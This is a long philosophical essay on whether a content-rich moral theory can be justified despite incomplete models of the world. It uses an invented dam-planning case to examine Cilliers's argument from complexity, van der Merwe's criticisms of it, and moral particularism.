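# Can a content-rich moral theory be justified when our models of the world are incomplete?

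## The question and the terms it needs

Moral theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes acts right or wrong and things good or bad. The best-known theories are definite about both. *Moral Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) briefly summarizes two of them: classical utilitarians hold that the right act promotes pleasure, and W. D. Ross held that it is the act that best accords with a person's several duties, weighed against each other. Defenders of such theories commonly take them to bind everyone in similar circumstances, and many also take them to hold regardless of what anyone later learns about the world.

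Some philosophers deny that anyone can fix a theory of this kind in advance. They point out that people make choices using models, simplified descriptions that keep some features of a situation and leave out others, and that deciding what to leave out already requires judging what matters. On this view, people make moral judgments before they can apply the theory to a case, and a better model may show that the theory itself was wrong. Rationalists, who think that reason alone can establish at least some moral truths, reply that ignorance of the world makes a principle hard to apply but does not change the principle.

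The question matters in practice because people write constitutions, statutes and professional codes long before they understand everything those rules will govern. If they can settle the basic principles first, later discoveries change only what the principles imply in particular cases. Otherwise, the principles will reflect their writers' ignorance, and later generations will need a way to revise them. Everyday moral judgments also depend on whether basic principles can be justified. The encyclopedia article *Moral Principles* describes how people defend a rule such as "adultery is wrong" by appealing to a more general one, perhaps that one ought not to break up families, and continue until they reach a principle that rests on no other. The article argues that unless they can justify some ultimate principle of this kind, they cannot justify any other moral judgment.

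### An invented dam

A river authority has to decide whether to build a dam above a town that floods. Its planners' model includes three things: deaths from floods, electricity, and households that would lose their homes. They score these on a single scale where doing nothing is zero. The electricity adds 40 points and the displacement subtracts 90. The lives saved add 200 if a severe flood comes during the dam's lifetime, and otherwise the dam saves nobody. The authority's hydrologists put the chance of such a flood at one half.

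| | Severe flood (0.5) | No severe flood (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 200 + 40 − 90 = 150 | 40 − 90 = −50 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

To find the expected score of building, the planners multiply each outcome's score by its probability and add the results, which gives 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50. So they recommend the dam. Their table omits a downstream fishery that the dam would ruin and a burial ground on the valley floor that the reservoir would cover.

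Both omissions are realistic. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body, began a review of large dams in 1998. It found that even in the 1990s planners had in many cases not adequately assessed the effects on livelihoods downstream, according to the World Rainforest Movement's *The World Commission on Dams Report*, which also lists burial sites among the losses. ICOMOS, the international council for monuments and sites, reports that most dams were planned without any investigation of cultural and archaeological remains. It also reports that the risk to ancestral graves is one of the main reasons the Himba people of Namibia oppose a planned dam at Epupa.

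Even experienced people leave things out. Kader Asmal, who chaired the World Commission on Dams, had run South Africa's water ministry. In his preface to the commission's report, *Dams and Development* (2000), he describes the typical dam as he used to picture it, with cheap power, fewer floods and a collapse of native fish. He then found dams that generated no electricity, dams that boosted fisheries and dams that caused deadly floods, and concluded that there is no typical dam.

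### Theories, principles and their support

A normative theory is about what people ought to do or value, so "river authorities ought to do the most good they can" belongs to a normative theory. "River authorities count what is easy to count" belongs to a descriptive theory because it is about what they actually do.

A moral theory is content-rich if it contains claims about which things are good or which acts are required, and so can settle particular cases. For example, "The right act is the one that produces the most welfare" gives a verdict on the dam once the welfare figures are known. A contentless principle, which philosophers also call formal or substantively empty, constrains how people choose or justify a choice without specifying any good or any required act. For example, "Treat like cases alike" rules out building a dam for one town and none for an identical town, but allows dams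 for both or for neither.

The distinction between the two is sometimes unclear. Virtue ethicists hold that the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically perform in the circumstances. This looks like a content-rich claim, but it gives the planners very little guidance until someone spells out the virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standing complaint that virtue ethics offers no account of what people's obligations are.

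A person has a priori justification for a claim if she needs no experience as evidence for it, even if she needed experience to acquire the concepts. Her justification is empirical if it does rely on experience as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* uses the example of bachelors. We need some experience of the world to learn what a bachelor is, but after that we can know that all bachelors are unmarried without doing a survey, which we would need to find out whether they are untidy. One moral claim that might be known a priori is that no person's good is more important than anyone else's. The claim that the dam would ruin the fishery is empirical, because someone has to study the river to support it.

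On a familiar rationalist picture, people know the fundamental moral principle a priori and infer everyday verdicts from it together with empirical facts. A rationalist can therefore claim to know the principle a priori without claiming that anyone could work out whether to build this dam without empirical facts.

An analytic claim is true because of what its words mean, while a synthetic claim, if true, is true for some further reason. "Murder is wrong" is analytic if "murder" just means wrongful killing. "Flooding a burial ground is wrong" is synthetic, because the meaning of "burial ground" doesn't settle whether flooding one is wrong. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can draw this distinction clearly, though most philosophers still accept it.

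The distinction between analytic and synthetic claims is about meaning, while the distinction between a priori and a posteriori claims is about evidence, so a claim can be a priori without being analytic. Kant, for example, thought that moral truths are synthetic and that reason alone establishes them. The dispute over incomplete models is mostly about claims of that sort. No discovery about rivers could refute an analytic claim such as "murder is wrong", but that claim doesn't help us decide which deaths would count as murder if the dam fails.

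The arguments about ignorance rely heavily on the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. A criterion specifies what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing. "The right act is the one with the best consequences" is a criterion. "Hold hearings in every affected village and build only if most of them agree" is a procedure, and an authority might adopt it because officials who use it bring about better consequences than officials who rely on their own calculations. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, thought people should not apply the principle of utility in every case.

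Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Critics had objected that the view fails in practice or leads to paradox when people try to apply it to concrete situations. Bales answered that they had not distinguished sharply enough between accounts of what makes acts right and procedures for deciding. But if nobody can ever tell which act meets a criterion, it is fair to ask what the criterion is for. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "Useability Demand" for the requirement that people be able to use an acceptable moral principle to guide their decisions.

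### Three ways for a model to fall short

People who call a model incomplete can mean quite different things by it, and the dam case contains three of them.

The planners do not know whether a severe flood will come, and their probability of one half may be a poor estimate. If better rainfall records lowered it to 0.2, the expected score of building would fall to 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × (−50) = −10, and the recommendation would reverse. Every agent faces factual ignorance of this sort. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts from the observation that most of the consequences of any act are unpredictable when the agent decides. But the planners know what they are ignorant of. They have given the flood a column and a probability, and they know what kind of evidence would improve the estimate.

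The burial ground is a different case, because it has never occurred to anyone that there might be graves under what the authority's maps show as scrub. The planners have assigned graves no probability at all, rather than a low one. This is unawareness, which Steele and Stefánsson call "limited awareness" in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision there and then, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

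The definition is deliberately broad, covering both absent-mindedness and cases in which people lack the concepts they would need. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative, and the country's contribution to climate change played no part in the reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson say that the choice of hydropower was arguably right, but that those who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it. Standard decision theory does not help here because it takes the list of possibilities as given. The planners cannot commission a study of something that has not occurred to them, but they can suspect that their list is too short, search more widely, and leave room to change course.

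Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given and study only her grasp of what might happen, so their work is not an attack on fixed moral principles. An argument from unawareness to the revision of a moral theory needs a further claim, that people can be unaware of kinds of value as well as of events. This claim has some plausibility. Suppose that the planners learn of the graves but can think about land only in terms of its price. They would know about the graves but lack a concept they need to see why the graves matter.

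The fishery is missing for yet another reason. The planners know about it, but they ended their study at the dam wall because their brief was floods and power. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, call this kind of choice a representational decision and distinguish it from endorsing a factual claim. In their example, researchers running a clinical trial compare the drug adalimumab with methotrexate but not with sulfasalazine. The researchers have asserted nothing false about sulfasalazine, but their choice means the trial will provide no information on how well it works. On their account, models are adequate or inadequate for a purpose rather than true or false, and purposes reflect values.

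So the planners' table may contain no errors. If they extend the study downstream and score the loss of the fishery at 70, the expected value of building drops from 50 to −20. Hydrologists can help estimate the 70, but they cannot determine from river data alone whether the fishers' losses belong in the table. Once the graves are discovered, the planners face a similar decision about them, because a model can represent a burial ground as a relocation cost per grave or as a place that nobody may flood. Harvard and Winsberg group decisions about how to represent a thing with decisions about whether to represent it.

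Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, made this the starting point of his ethics. *Modesty is a Virtue*, in Theory, Culture & Society, summarises him as saying that ethics is part of dealing with complex things from the beginning, because nobody can be certain what to put into a model and what to leave out. A utilitarian can agree with nearly all of that and still argue for a settled moral theory. She will say that the planners were wrong to stop at the wall because the fishers' welfare counts, and that it takes a settled theory to explain why. The two sides therefore largely agree that values enter into modelling, but they dispute whether those values must themselves stay open to revision.

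### Where the positions part

Cilliers and like-minded writers conclude that no content-rich theory can hold good in advance. According to Woermann's *The ethics of living* (2016), traditional theorists either defend a priori obligations or formulate a moral purpose, then translate the result into principles and rules. She argues that if one accepts complexity, moral meaning does not stay fixed as this approach requires. Cilliers and his colleagues instead offer a contentless principle, the "provisional imperative", that people should keep their choices and justifications open to revision. Rationalists keep content-rich principles that they claim to know a priori. Some philosophers take a position between these two, keeping the content but making it provisional, so that people act on a principle now and revise it later, much as scientists revise a hypothesis. Others set aside which theory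 is true and ask how to act under moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral claims are true, rather than about the facts) or how much a limited judge should trust her own moral views.

Philosophers disagree about whether basic principles depend on facts. Suppose the authority learns how many people live off the fishery and drops the dam. It may have changed its principles, or it may have applied an old one, that people's livelihoods matter, to a new fact. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that every principle that rests on a fact also depends on a further principle that does not. Others treat principles as conjectures, with no such foundation, and let moral experience correct any of them. *Moral Principles* objects that if particular judgments refute a principle, something has to show that those judgments are correct, and this method does not.

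Another question is whether form alone can yield content. Kant thought it could, and *Moral Principles* follows him in outline. If moral principles are objective but cannot rest on anything outside morality, then the form of moral discourse must itself require some of them. In the case of the dam, officials would commit themselves to something about the fishers just by offering reasons for their decision. The provisional imperative is also formal, but Cilliers and his colleagues do not expect it to yield a list of duties.

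Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance undermines a theory or only its use. If criterion and procedure are separate, as Bales holds, "build whatever does the most good" can be true even if no authority ever finds out what that is, and every gap in the planners' table is a problem for the planners, not for the theory. Someone who accepts the Useability Demand will count at least some of the gaps against the theory. Missing concepts are probably the hardest case for defenders of a fixed criterion. A planner who cannot see what a grave means to a family is unsure how to apply "the most good", but she may also have an incomplete idea of what "good" covers, so her trouble may not be only one of application.

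## The argument from complexity against fixed moral rules

Paul Cilliers, an electrical engineer who became a philosopher, based his ethics on a distinction between complicated and complex systems. A jumbo jet is complicated. It has many parts, but engineers can describe it exactly. In a tribute in Theory, Culture & Society, Oliver Human recalls Cilliers's remark that mayonnaise is complex. The properties of a complex system depend on how its components interact with one another and with their surroundings, and no description of it is exact. Cilliers also classed languages, brains and societies as complex.

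He taught at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, where Minka Woermann and Rika Preiser developed his position, which he called "critical complexity". Their argument against final moral theories has six steps:

1. A complex system has no complete description shorter than itself.
2. Any model that people can use is shorter than the system, so it leaves something out.
3. The parts of a complex system interact non-linearly, so what a model leaves out may matter, and nobody can say in advance how much.
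4. No model settles what its makers should leave out. They have to choose, and the choice is a normative one.
5. Ethical frameworks are themselves models of a complex world.
6. Therefore no moral theory with substantive content is final.

In *The ethics of complexity and the complexity of ethics*, Woermann and Cilliers (2012) use "the ethics of complexity" for questions about the nature and status of modelling choices. They use "the complexity of ethics" for a further claim, that ethics is itself contingent and recursive. Someone could accept everything they say about modelling and still reject that claim, which enters the argument at step 5.

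### Incompressibility and non-linearity

A description compresses a thing if it is shorter than the thing and still lets someone recover every detail. Mathematicians have an exact version of this idea for strings of digits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 compress easily, to "write 01 half a million times". Most strings do not compress like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings to describe them, so at least one string of every length has no description shorter than itself. Similar counting shows that fewer than one string in 500 has a description ten or more digits shorter.

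Cilliers made a looser claim about systems in the world. Ragnar van der Merwe, a philosopher at the University of Johannesburg and a critic of the group, quotes him in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity* (2021) as holding that complexity is "incompressible" and that reducing it always distorts it. Cilliers (2005) argues in *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism* that fully understanding a complex system would require understanding it in all its complexity. Because the system is open to its environment, one would also have to understand the environment, which is complex too. Woermann, Human and Preiser add in *General complexity* that models are static while the things they represent keep changing. On their account, even a complete survey of the river from last year would be wrong about it now.

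Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, went further and argued that a complex system has no largest model, meaning one from which every other correct model of the system could be derived. Machines, he held, do have one. For example, a full list of a clock's gears and their positions yields models of its hands and chime. Each model of a complex system captures something that others miss, so if Rosen was right, more time and money would never make a model of such a system complete. Other theorists have disputed his argument that living things are complex in this sense.

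A model of an incompressible system can sometimes omit details safely. No short description gives the position of every molecule in a gas, yet physicists can predict the molecules' average behaviour accurately. *Complexity and Philosophy*, a 2006 essay by Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson, attributes this to the molecules' statistical independence. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, and the effects can feed back into the conditions that produced them. The system is then non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. Positive feedback can turn a small disturbance into a very large one, and negative feedback can make a large one die away.

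Suppose the dam's planners extend their model to the fishery. They measure the stock of fish, s, as a fraction of the most the river can hold, and they use a textbook formula in which next year's stock is 4 × s × (1 − s). They count a starting stock of 0.300, but they have left out a small creek whose fish would have raised the figure to 0.301. After five years the forecasts from the two figures are still similar, at 0.09 and 0.07. After ten years they are 0.04 and 0.62, so the planners expect the fishery to be close to collapse, when they would have expected it to be doing well if they had counted the creek. But if the fish breed more slowly, so that the formula has a 2 in place of the 4, the forecast settles at 0.50 within five years whether or not the planners count the creek.

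The "may" in step 3 is therefore important. Cilliers himself thought that complex systems mostly have robust structures and are not poised between chaos and order. A planner cannot conclude that her forecast is worthless just because she has left something out. To judge that, she needs to know something about the feedbacks, and her knowledge of those will be incomplete too.

### From choosing a model to choosing a moral framework

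Cilliers argues for step 4 by saying there is "no framework for frameworks". People know complex things only from within some framework, and because they are finite, they cannot step outside all frameworks to check which one is correct, so they have to choose one. He says the choice need not be arbitrary, but people will have to keep revising it. He also thinks that anyone who claims to have calculated everything is avoiding responsibility for their choices.

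A modelling choice can be "normative" because there are standards for making it well, or because it can wrong someone. When a chemist models mayonnaise and ignores the colour of the bowl, her choice is normative only in the first sense. She could have chosen badly, but the choice wrongs nobody. The planners' choice to end their study at the dam wall was normative in the second sense too, because it put the fishers' livelihoods at risk. Step 4 is plausible as a claim about ethics only for models that guide decisions affecting others. That is probably enough for the argument, since moral theories are mostly about such decisions.

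Our models could be incomplete because of our own limits or because of the nature of the world. The French philosopher and sociologist Edgar Morin used "restricted complexity" for the view that complexity is a difficulty researchers can overcome, and "general complexity" for the view that it is a permanent feature of things. Woermann and colleagues defend the general view, holding that there is no simple, objective reality behind our models that a better model could capture. Cilliers's 2005 argument relies mainly on human limits, which is a safer premise but supports a weaker conclusion. If those limits are the only obstacle, a complete and final moral theory might exist even though nobody could ever write it down.

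The group needs the bolder claim about reality to rule that out, and it draws much of its support for that claim from Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher associated with deconstruction. Derrida argued that a word gets its meaning only from its differences from other words, and that its meaning is therefore never complete. This may be right about language, but the group would need a further argument to show that duties are like words in this respect.

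The group's account of moral choice also draws heavily on Derrida, particularly his idea of undecidability. He argued in "Force of Law" that a person who merely applies a rule has not really decided anything, because she has only carried out a calculation. To really decide, she has to go through what he called the undecidable, in which she must take the relevant rules into account but they do not settle her case. Undecidability is different from hesitation, and it does not make every answer equally good.

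According to van der Merwe's *How Darwin can help Post-Structuralists Maintain that Apartheid was Unconditionally Unjust* (2024), Cilliers and his colleagues argue that the world's complexity leaves people without a formula for action, so they have to choose, and by choosing they become responsible. Cilliers also wrote of an "impossibility of justice", which Derrida called an aporia, or impasse. Moral convictions seem to need a standard that holds in every context, but nobody has access to one. Cilliers advised accepting both sides of this dilemma and following moral rules "as if they were universal rules".

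The account fits hard cases better than easy ones. A doctor who refuses a bribe to poison her patient has no difficult choice to make. If she simply applies the rule against murder, it would be odd to say that she has decided less, or taken less responsibility, than a colleague who had to think about it.

Heylighen and colleagues argue most directly from the limits of models to ethics. They write that because nobody can completely describe a complex system, nobody can draw up fixed and final rules for controlling how it behaves. In their view, complexity theory can show that people who deal with social life always have to make moral choices, and that no external principle will resolve their dilemmas for good. They do not claim that it can supply a better ethical system.

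In *Complexity, postmodernism and the bioethical dilemma*, De Roubaix and Cilliers (2008) use the argument against principlism, the approach that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress ask clinicians to respect patients' autonomy, benefit them, avoid harming them and act justly. Suppose a man with kidney failure wants to stop dialysis. He is lucid but has been low since his wife died, and his daughter begs the doctor to change his mind. Respect for autonomy favours letting him stop and beneficence favours persuasion, and the doctor also has to judge whether grief is distorting his judgment. De Roubaix and Cilliers argue that nobody can objectively reduce the specific factors in such a case to something general. Whoever decides has to accept responsibility for the outcome, even if she could not fully predict it, and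 cannot shift that responsibility onto an a priori principle.

Beauchamp and Childress would agree with much of this. They treat each principle as binding unless another outweighs it, and they expect clinicians to spell out the principles and balance them case by case. The point about responsibility is correct, but it is not an objection to the principles. A doctor who misjudged a patient's state of mind could not excuse herself by saying she acted on respect for autonomy, even if that principle were true for all time.

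### Fixed aims and flat prohibitions

Heylighen and colleagues write about rules for controlling a system, and a moral theory need not contain any. In chess, there are far too many possible games to list, so every strategy is provisional. Players have given up openings that earlier generations trusted, but the definition of checkmate has not changed. Similarly, a utilitarian can indefinitely revise her methods for raising welfare (her decision procedure, in Bales's terms) while still holding that welfare is what counts (her criterion).

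Cilliers could answer that people invented chess and stipulated what counts as winning, whereas nobody stipulated what is good. On his view, people's ideas of the good come from the same limited frameworks as their strategies. That may be true, but it amounts to step 5, and the incompleteness of models of rivers and hospitals does not establish it.

A moral theory can ignore most features of an act without being incomplete, so its resemblance to a model is misleading. The resemblance gives Step 5 some initial appeal, because someone who holds a moral theory attends to a few features of an act, such as the pain it causes or the promise it breaks, and ignores the rest. But when the planners omit the creek, their model falls short of the river because the creek is still there. A utilitarian ignores the colour of a man's shirt because she thinks it has no bearing on how she ought to treat him,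 and if she is right, she has left out nothing that matters. We can call her theory incomplete only if we already believe that something besides welfare matters morally, which is an ordinary moral objection. Woermann and Cilliers would resist this picture, since they regard ethics as part of what makes up knowledge and identity, and not as a system that dictates right action. Someone who thinks of morality as a set of truths about what people owe each other will want a reason to give that view up.

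Prohibitions are a further problem for the argument. To obey a ban on torture, an interrogator needs to know what she is doing to the prisoner, but she doesn't need to predict how her society will develop, and she can always obey by stopping. An official who wants to make an exception does need a model of the situation. He has to believe that the suspect knows where a bomb is, that pain will make the suspect tell the truth, and that permitting torture in this case will not lead to permitting it in others. If models of complex situations are as unreliable as Cilliers thought, that is a reason to keep the ban fixed.

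The argument from complexity has more force when applied to the question of what counts as torture. The United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984 covers severe pain that officials inflict, instigate or knowingly allow, and it excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. It therefore does not cover a man who torments his wife without any official's knowledge. The drafters chose where to draw the line, and later drafters may choose differently. However, disagreement about borderline cases does not cast doubt on the clear ones. The convention also rules out war or public emergency as a justification for torture.

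### Whether the argument assumes that openness is good

If every moral framework is incomplete, people should expect mistakes. To conclude that they should keep their frameworks open to revision, as the group's own "provisional imperative" requires, they also need to think the mistakes are worth correcting.

Critical complexity writers seem to take the value of openness for granted. Cilliers objects to self-assured positions because they cut off further investigation, which is an objection only for people who want investigation to continue. Woermann and colleagues describe the logic behind their ethics as serving an "always renewable openness". In *The Problem of Complexity*, Preiser (2012) acknowledges that critics in what she calls the post-structuralist tradition, to which Derrida belongs, give up any objective ground for choosing the norms from which they criticise. She proposes that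 critics find a provisional grounding by holding opposed positions together without reducing either to the other. But a person could hold openness and closure together in this way and still need a reason to prefer openness.

A simpler defence of openness is that anyone with an aim has some reason to find out if she is pursuing it badly, so openness needs no special value of its own. This defence works only up to a point, because staying open has drawbacks. A farmer below the dam will not plant an orchard if the river authority reconsiders the whole scheme every year. A ban on torture protects prisoners partly because officials know that it is not up for discussion during an emergency. Cilliers's own view is that a complex system can sustain itself only if part of it, which he calls its memory, changes more slowly than its environment. On this account, a society might do well to have some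 moral rules that are very hard to change.

### Cilliers's defence of modest positions

Cilliers called his position "modest", by which he meant being careful about how far one's claims reach and what makes them possible. He insisted that this position was responsible, not weak, and that failing to acknowledge complexity is an ethical error as well as a technical one. In the 2005 paper he defends modest positions against three charges.

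Cilliers answers the charge of relativism by saying that "limited" knowledge is not the same as "any" knowledge. No procedure can decide in advance which description of a system is correct, but some descriptions give more interesting results than others. He calls the relativist a "disappointed foundationalist", someone who gave up after failing to find the guarantee of knowledge they had hoped for, and people who never expected a guarantee have no such reason to give up.

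This is a good reply about models of physical things. Human reports that Cilliers liked to say "the world speaks back", and a forecast that a fishery will be healthy fails if the fish die. It is less clear what could show that a moral framework is wrong. If the planners decide that the fishers' losses count for nothing, no measurement will contradict them. The fishers may protest, but planners who follow this framework will disregard the protest. Cilliers's reply therefore leaves moral relativism largely unanswered.

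The charge of performative contradiction comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who made it against Derrida. A speaker commits this error when what she says conflicts with her act of saying it, as when someone uses reasons to argue that there is no such thing as reason. Cilliers admits that his own claim looks vulnerable, since "we can never have complete knowledge of complex systems" sounds like a complete and final statement about complex systems. He answers that the test favours boasts over careful remarks, which makes it little use for complex subjects. "When I am rational I will always be right" passes easily, he says, while "perhaps some sentences are not perfectly clear" has trouble passing.

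He concedes too much here. The careful remark is consistent, because it can be perfectly clear while other sentences are not. His own claim is also consistent, because a person can know one general fact about complex systems without knowing everything about any of them, just as she can know that no pocket map shows every tree without having counted the trees. So the charge fails against his claim about knowledge. It is a more serious objection to step 6 if "no substantive moral theory is final" is itself a substantive moral claim, because then it would have to be provisional too.

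The remaining charge is vagueness. Cilliers concedes that it is often deserved, and complains about academics who use words like "chaos" and "complexity" to make acceptable noises. But he sees no reason why modest claims must be vague. People understand a claim when they can distinguish it from others, which they can do even if it holds only within limits. For example, "The stock will fall below a tenth of capacity within ten years, unless the creek matters" is modest, clear and easy to test. The reply succeeds for claims about systems, but the moral advice that comes with it is much less definite, since "be modest about your values" gives the river authority very little guidance about the burial ground.

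### Van der Merwe's criticisms

In a 2021 paper on neural networks, Van der Merwe presses the group on whether some models are better than others. Neural networks are computer models made of many simple linked units, and they store what they learn in the strengths of the links rather than in a central set of rules. Cilliers thought that they represent complex systems better than rule-based models do, partly because they have no central controller whose failure would bring down the whole system. He also thought that every model is provisional and tied to a context. Van der Merwe argues that these views conflict, because Cilliers has a basis for preferring networks only if at least one judgment about models is more than contextual.

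Van der Merwe considers three replies Cilliers could make and rejects them all. Cilliers might say that networks are best by the standards of present-day science, but then quantum theory would be better than astrology only by present-day standards. He might assign networks to restricted complexity and Derrida's ideas to general complexity, but Derrida's followers distrust sharp divisions of that kind. Or he might accept the paradox, but then it is hard to see how any claim could count as knowledge.

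A fourth response is that someone can rank models without believing in a best one, just as seven is larger than five although there is no largest number. Cilliers said in 2005 that some descriptions are better than others, and he needs only that claim to prefer networks. The criticism does count against stronger claims in the group's writings, such as that there is no position from which to judge between perspectives, but the six-step argument does not depend on them.

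Van der Merwe (2026), in *Complexity, Post-Structuralism, and Consilience*, grants that all models of complex systems are incomplete but denies that this makes them equally good. His evidence is what the nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell called consilience, in which separate findings turn out to be consequences of one theory. Newton brought the motions of the planets and of falling bodies under the same laws. Climate scientists have combined work on ocean currents, the absorption of radiation and feedback into one account of warming. People who hold the wider theory understand more than those who hold only one part, although nobody understands everything. Van der Merwe adds that critical complexity is itself a view about all perspectives, and so is the kind of overview that its defenders say is impossible.

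He answers some likely objections. One is that overviews of overviews would go on forever, and he replies that the merging would in principle end once everything had merged. He agrees that studying a system in isolation is sometimes useful, but says that understanding grows when people see connections. He also accepts that consilience is not guaranteed to continue, since earlier attempts to unify science have failed.

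Part of Van der Merwe's criticism does not apply to Cilliers, who never held that all descriptions are equally good. The point about overviews does count against the claim that there is "no framework for frameworks". It also raises the possibility that moral frameworks could improve by merging, as theories of motion did, which the group has not ruled out. But Van der Merwe's examples all come from science, and he does not show that anything similar happens in ethics.

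The 2024 paper is the most damaging of the three for the group's ethics. In it, van der Merwe starts from the claim that apartheid, South Africa's legal system of racial segregation from 1948 to 1994, was unjust. Derrida and Cilliers both condemned it in the strongest terms. But van der Merwe argues that if all norms depend on context, the two can say only that it is "as if" apartheid was unjust, which sounds like make-believe. He notes that when Cilliers wrote that apartheid deserves "unconditional" rejection, he put the word in quotation marks. Derrida tried to avoid this problem by appealing to contexts that are old, stable and firmly established. Van der Merwe replies that a belief's age does not make it true, since by that standard the ancient belief that everything has a spirit would be true.

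The group can reply, in part, that people can be surer of a particular verdict than of any theory that explains it. People knew that dropped stones fall long before Newton, and they still knew it after Einstein replaced his theory. In the same way, someone might treat the injustice of apartheid as settled and all general theories of justice as open. This reply would let the group keep the verdict, but it would have to admit that some moral claims do not vary with context and give up its more sweeping statements.

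Van der Merwe also complains that Cilliers merely asserts his own values. Cilliers defined justice as keeping relations between people free of exploitation without destroying their differences, and he called respect for difference a value in itself. He cannot appeal to a universal standard to show that justice means this rather than, say, retribution, because he denies that anyone has such a standard. He also cannot derive his definition from complexity, since a tyrant could agree that his model of society is incomplete and conclude only that he needs more informers. I can find no reply to this in what Cilliers and his colleagues say about complexity.

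Van der Merwe's remedy is weaker than his criticism. He proposes that apartheid was unjust because it conflicts with "embodied rationality", a way of reasoning that humans evolved for living together and later applied to ethics. He accepts that this makes the verdict depend on human evolution, and replies that humans have only one evolutionary history. But he also notes that the moral sense at first covered only a person's own group. A defender of apartheid could claim to follow that older tendency, so van der Merwe would need a moral reason, not just a biological one, for preferring the wider sympathy that came later.

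The argument from complexity would be stronger if its defenders dropped the claim that moral frameworks are models and relied instead on what we know about the people who produce them. Those people have limited experience and concepts, and they have often failed to see that something mattered, just as the planners would fail to see that graves matter if they could think of them only as land with a price. We can reasonably expect any moral theory written today to have similar gaps. But this supports a weaker conclusion than step 6. It gives people a reason to doubt that they have found the final theory, but it does not show that no such theory exists, and they can still be much surer of some parts of morality than of others.

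## The argument that morality has no exact principles

Moral particularists also doubt that anyone can write down a complete moral theory, but their argument is about how reasons work and does not rely on the claim that complex systems are incompressible. They think even someone who knew every fact about a river would find no finite set of principles that gave the right verdict on every dam. Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, holds that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, according to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*.

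W. D. Ross thought that some features of an act, such as its being an act of gratitude, always count in its favour, but he saw little use in looking for exceptionless rules about what to do overall. Dancy goes further and denies that such features always count the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains. On his view, which he calls holism, a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. He calls the opposing view atomism. The particularists' favourite example is enjoyment, according to Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). If a man would enjoy something, that is normally a reason to help him do it, but if he would enjoy humiliating someone, his enjoyment counts against helping.

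### A promise that turns out to be void

Marta fishes below the planned dam and owns a house by the river. She has promised an agent for the builders that she will sell him the house on Friday, and she now regrets the promise. If nothing else is relevant, she ought to sell, because she promised.

Suppose her brother falls ill and has nowhere else to live. Perhaps she now ought to keep the house, but the promise still counts, and she owes the agent an apology and maybe some money. Ross can easily explain this as one duty outweighing another. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes a similar case. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when it turns out to have saved a life, then wrong again when it turns out to have caused many more deaths. The verdict reverses twice, but an atomist can say that the broken promise counted against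 the act throughout.

Now suppose that Marta's brother is well, but the agent got her promise by threatening to burn the house down. The police have since arrested the agent, so Marta has nothing left to fear. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai, 2019) describes the dominant view, on which a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform. On this view, Marta's promise is void rather than outweighed, and she does not owe the agent even an apology. Holists call the threat a "defeater". They use "enabler" for a background condition that lets a feature count as a reason, such as Marta's freedom to refuse.

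Saprai reports that the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a coerced promise can still change what the victim has reason to do, if the victim proposed it and the coercer did not dictate it. If Shiffrin is right and Marta offered the house to make the agent go away, Marta's promise has some force after all. The exception for coerced promises then has an exception of its own, and particularists expect such exceptions to continue without end.

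Atomists such as Joseph Raz reply that the holist has misdescribed the reason. They hold that everything relevant to judging an act belongs in the reasons for or against it, so Marta's reason to sell was that she had promised freely, not just that she had promised, and that reason counts wherever it is present. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a reason that included every condition would seldom occur twice, and people could hardly be said to act on it. Most people who keep a promise are thinking about the promise, not about the absence of arson threats. Atomism also does not reduce Marta's uncertainty, because on the atomist's view, if she cannot rule out a defeater, she cannot tell whether she has the complete reason.

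### From shifting reasons to missing principles

Holism does not by itself show that there are no exact principles. Richard Holton, in his half of Cullity and Holton, uses the example of a compost heap full of worms. Alkaline material improves a heap that is too acidic and harms one that is already too alkaline, so its value depends on context, as holists say the force of a reason does. But if worms do best at a pH of 7, the principle "add what brings the heap closer to 7" covers both cases.

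Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the same point about Kant. On their reading, Kant thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme moral principle, and otherwise does not count. He could therefore accept both holism and an exceptionless principle. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good is the same as being a pleasure free of malice, it is no accident that all such pleasures are good, even though pleasure counts in some cases and not in others.

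They are right about the logic, so particularists need another premise. Holton suggests that there are infinitely many morally relevant considerations, or at least too many to survey. Particularists usually agree that two situations with all the same non-moral features must also be morally the same. An endless list of complete descriptions, each with its verdict, would therefore be a true moral theory, and particularists deny only that a finite list could be one.

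Their evidence for the extra premise is that, for any proposed principle, we can think of a feature that would reverse its verdict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exceptions may all belong to a few kinds. For example, English contract law excuses people from their agreements on a short list of grounds, including duress, misrepresentation and mistake. But English judges did not accept economic pressure as duress until the 1970s, so a short list of grounds can still hide a growing list of exceptions.

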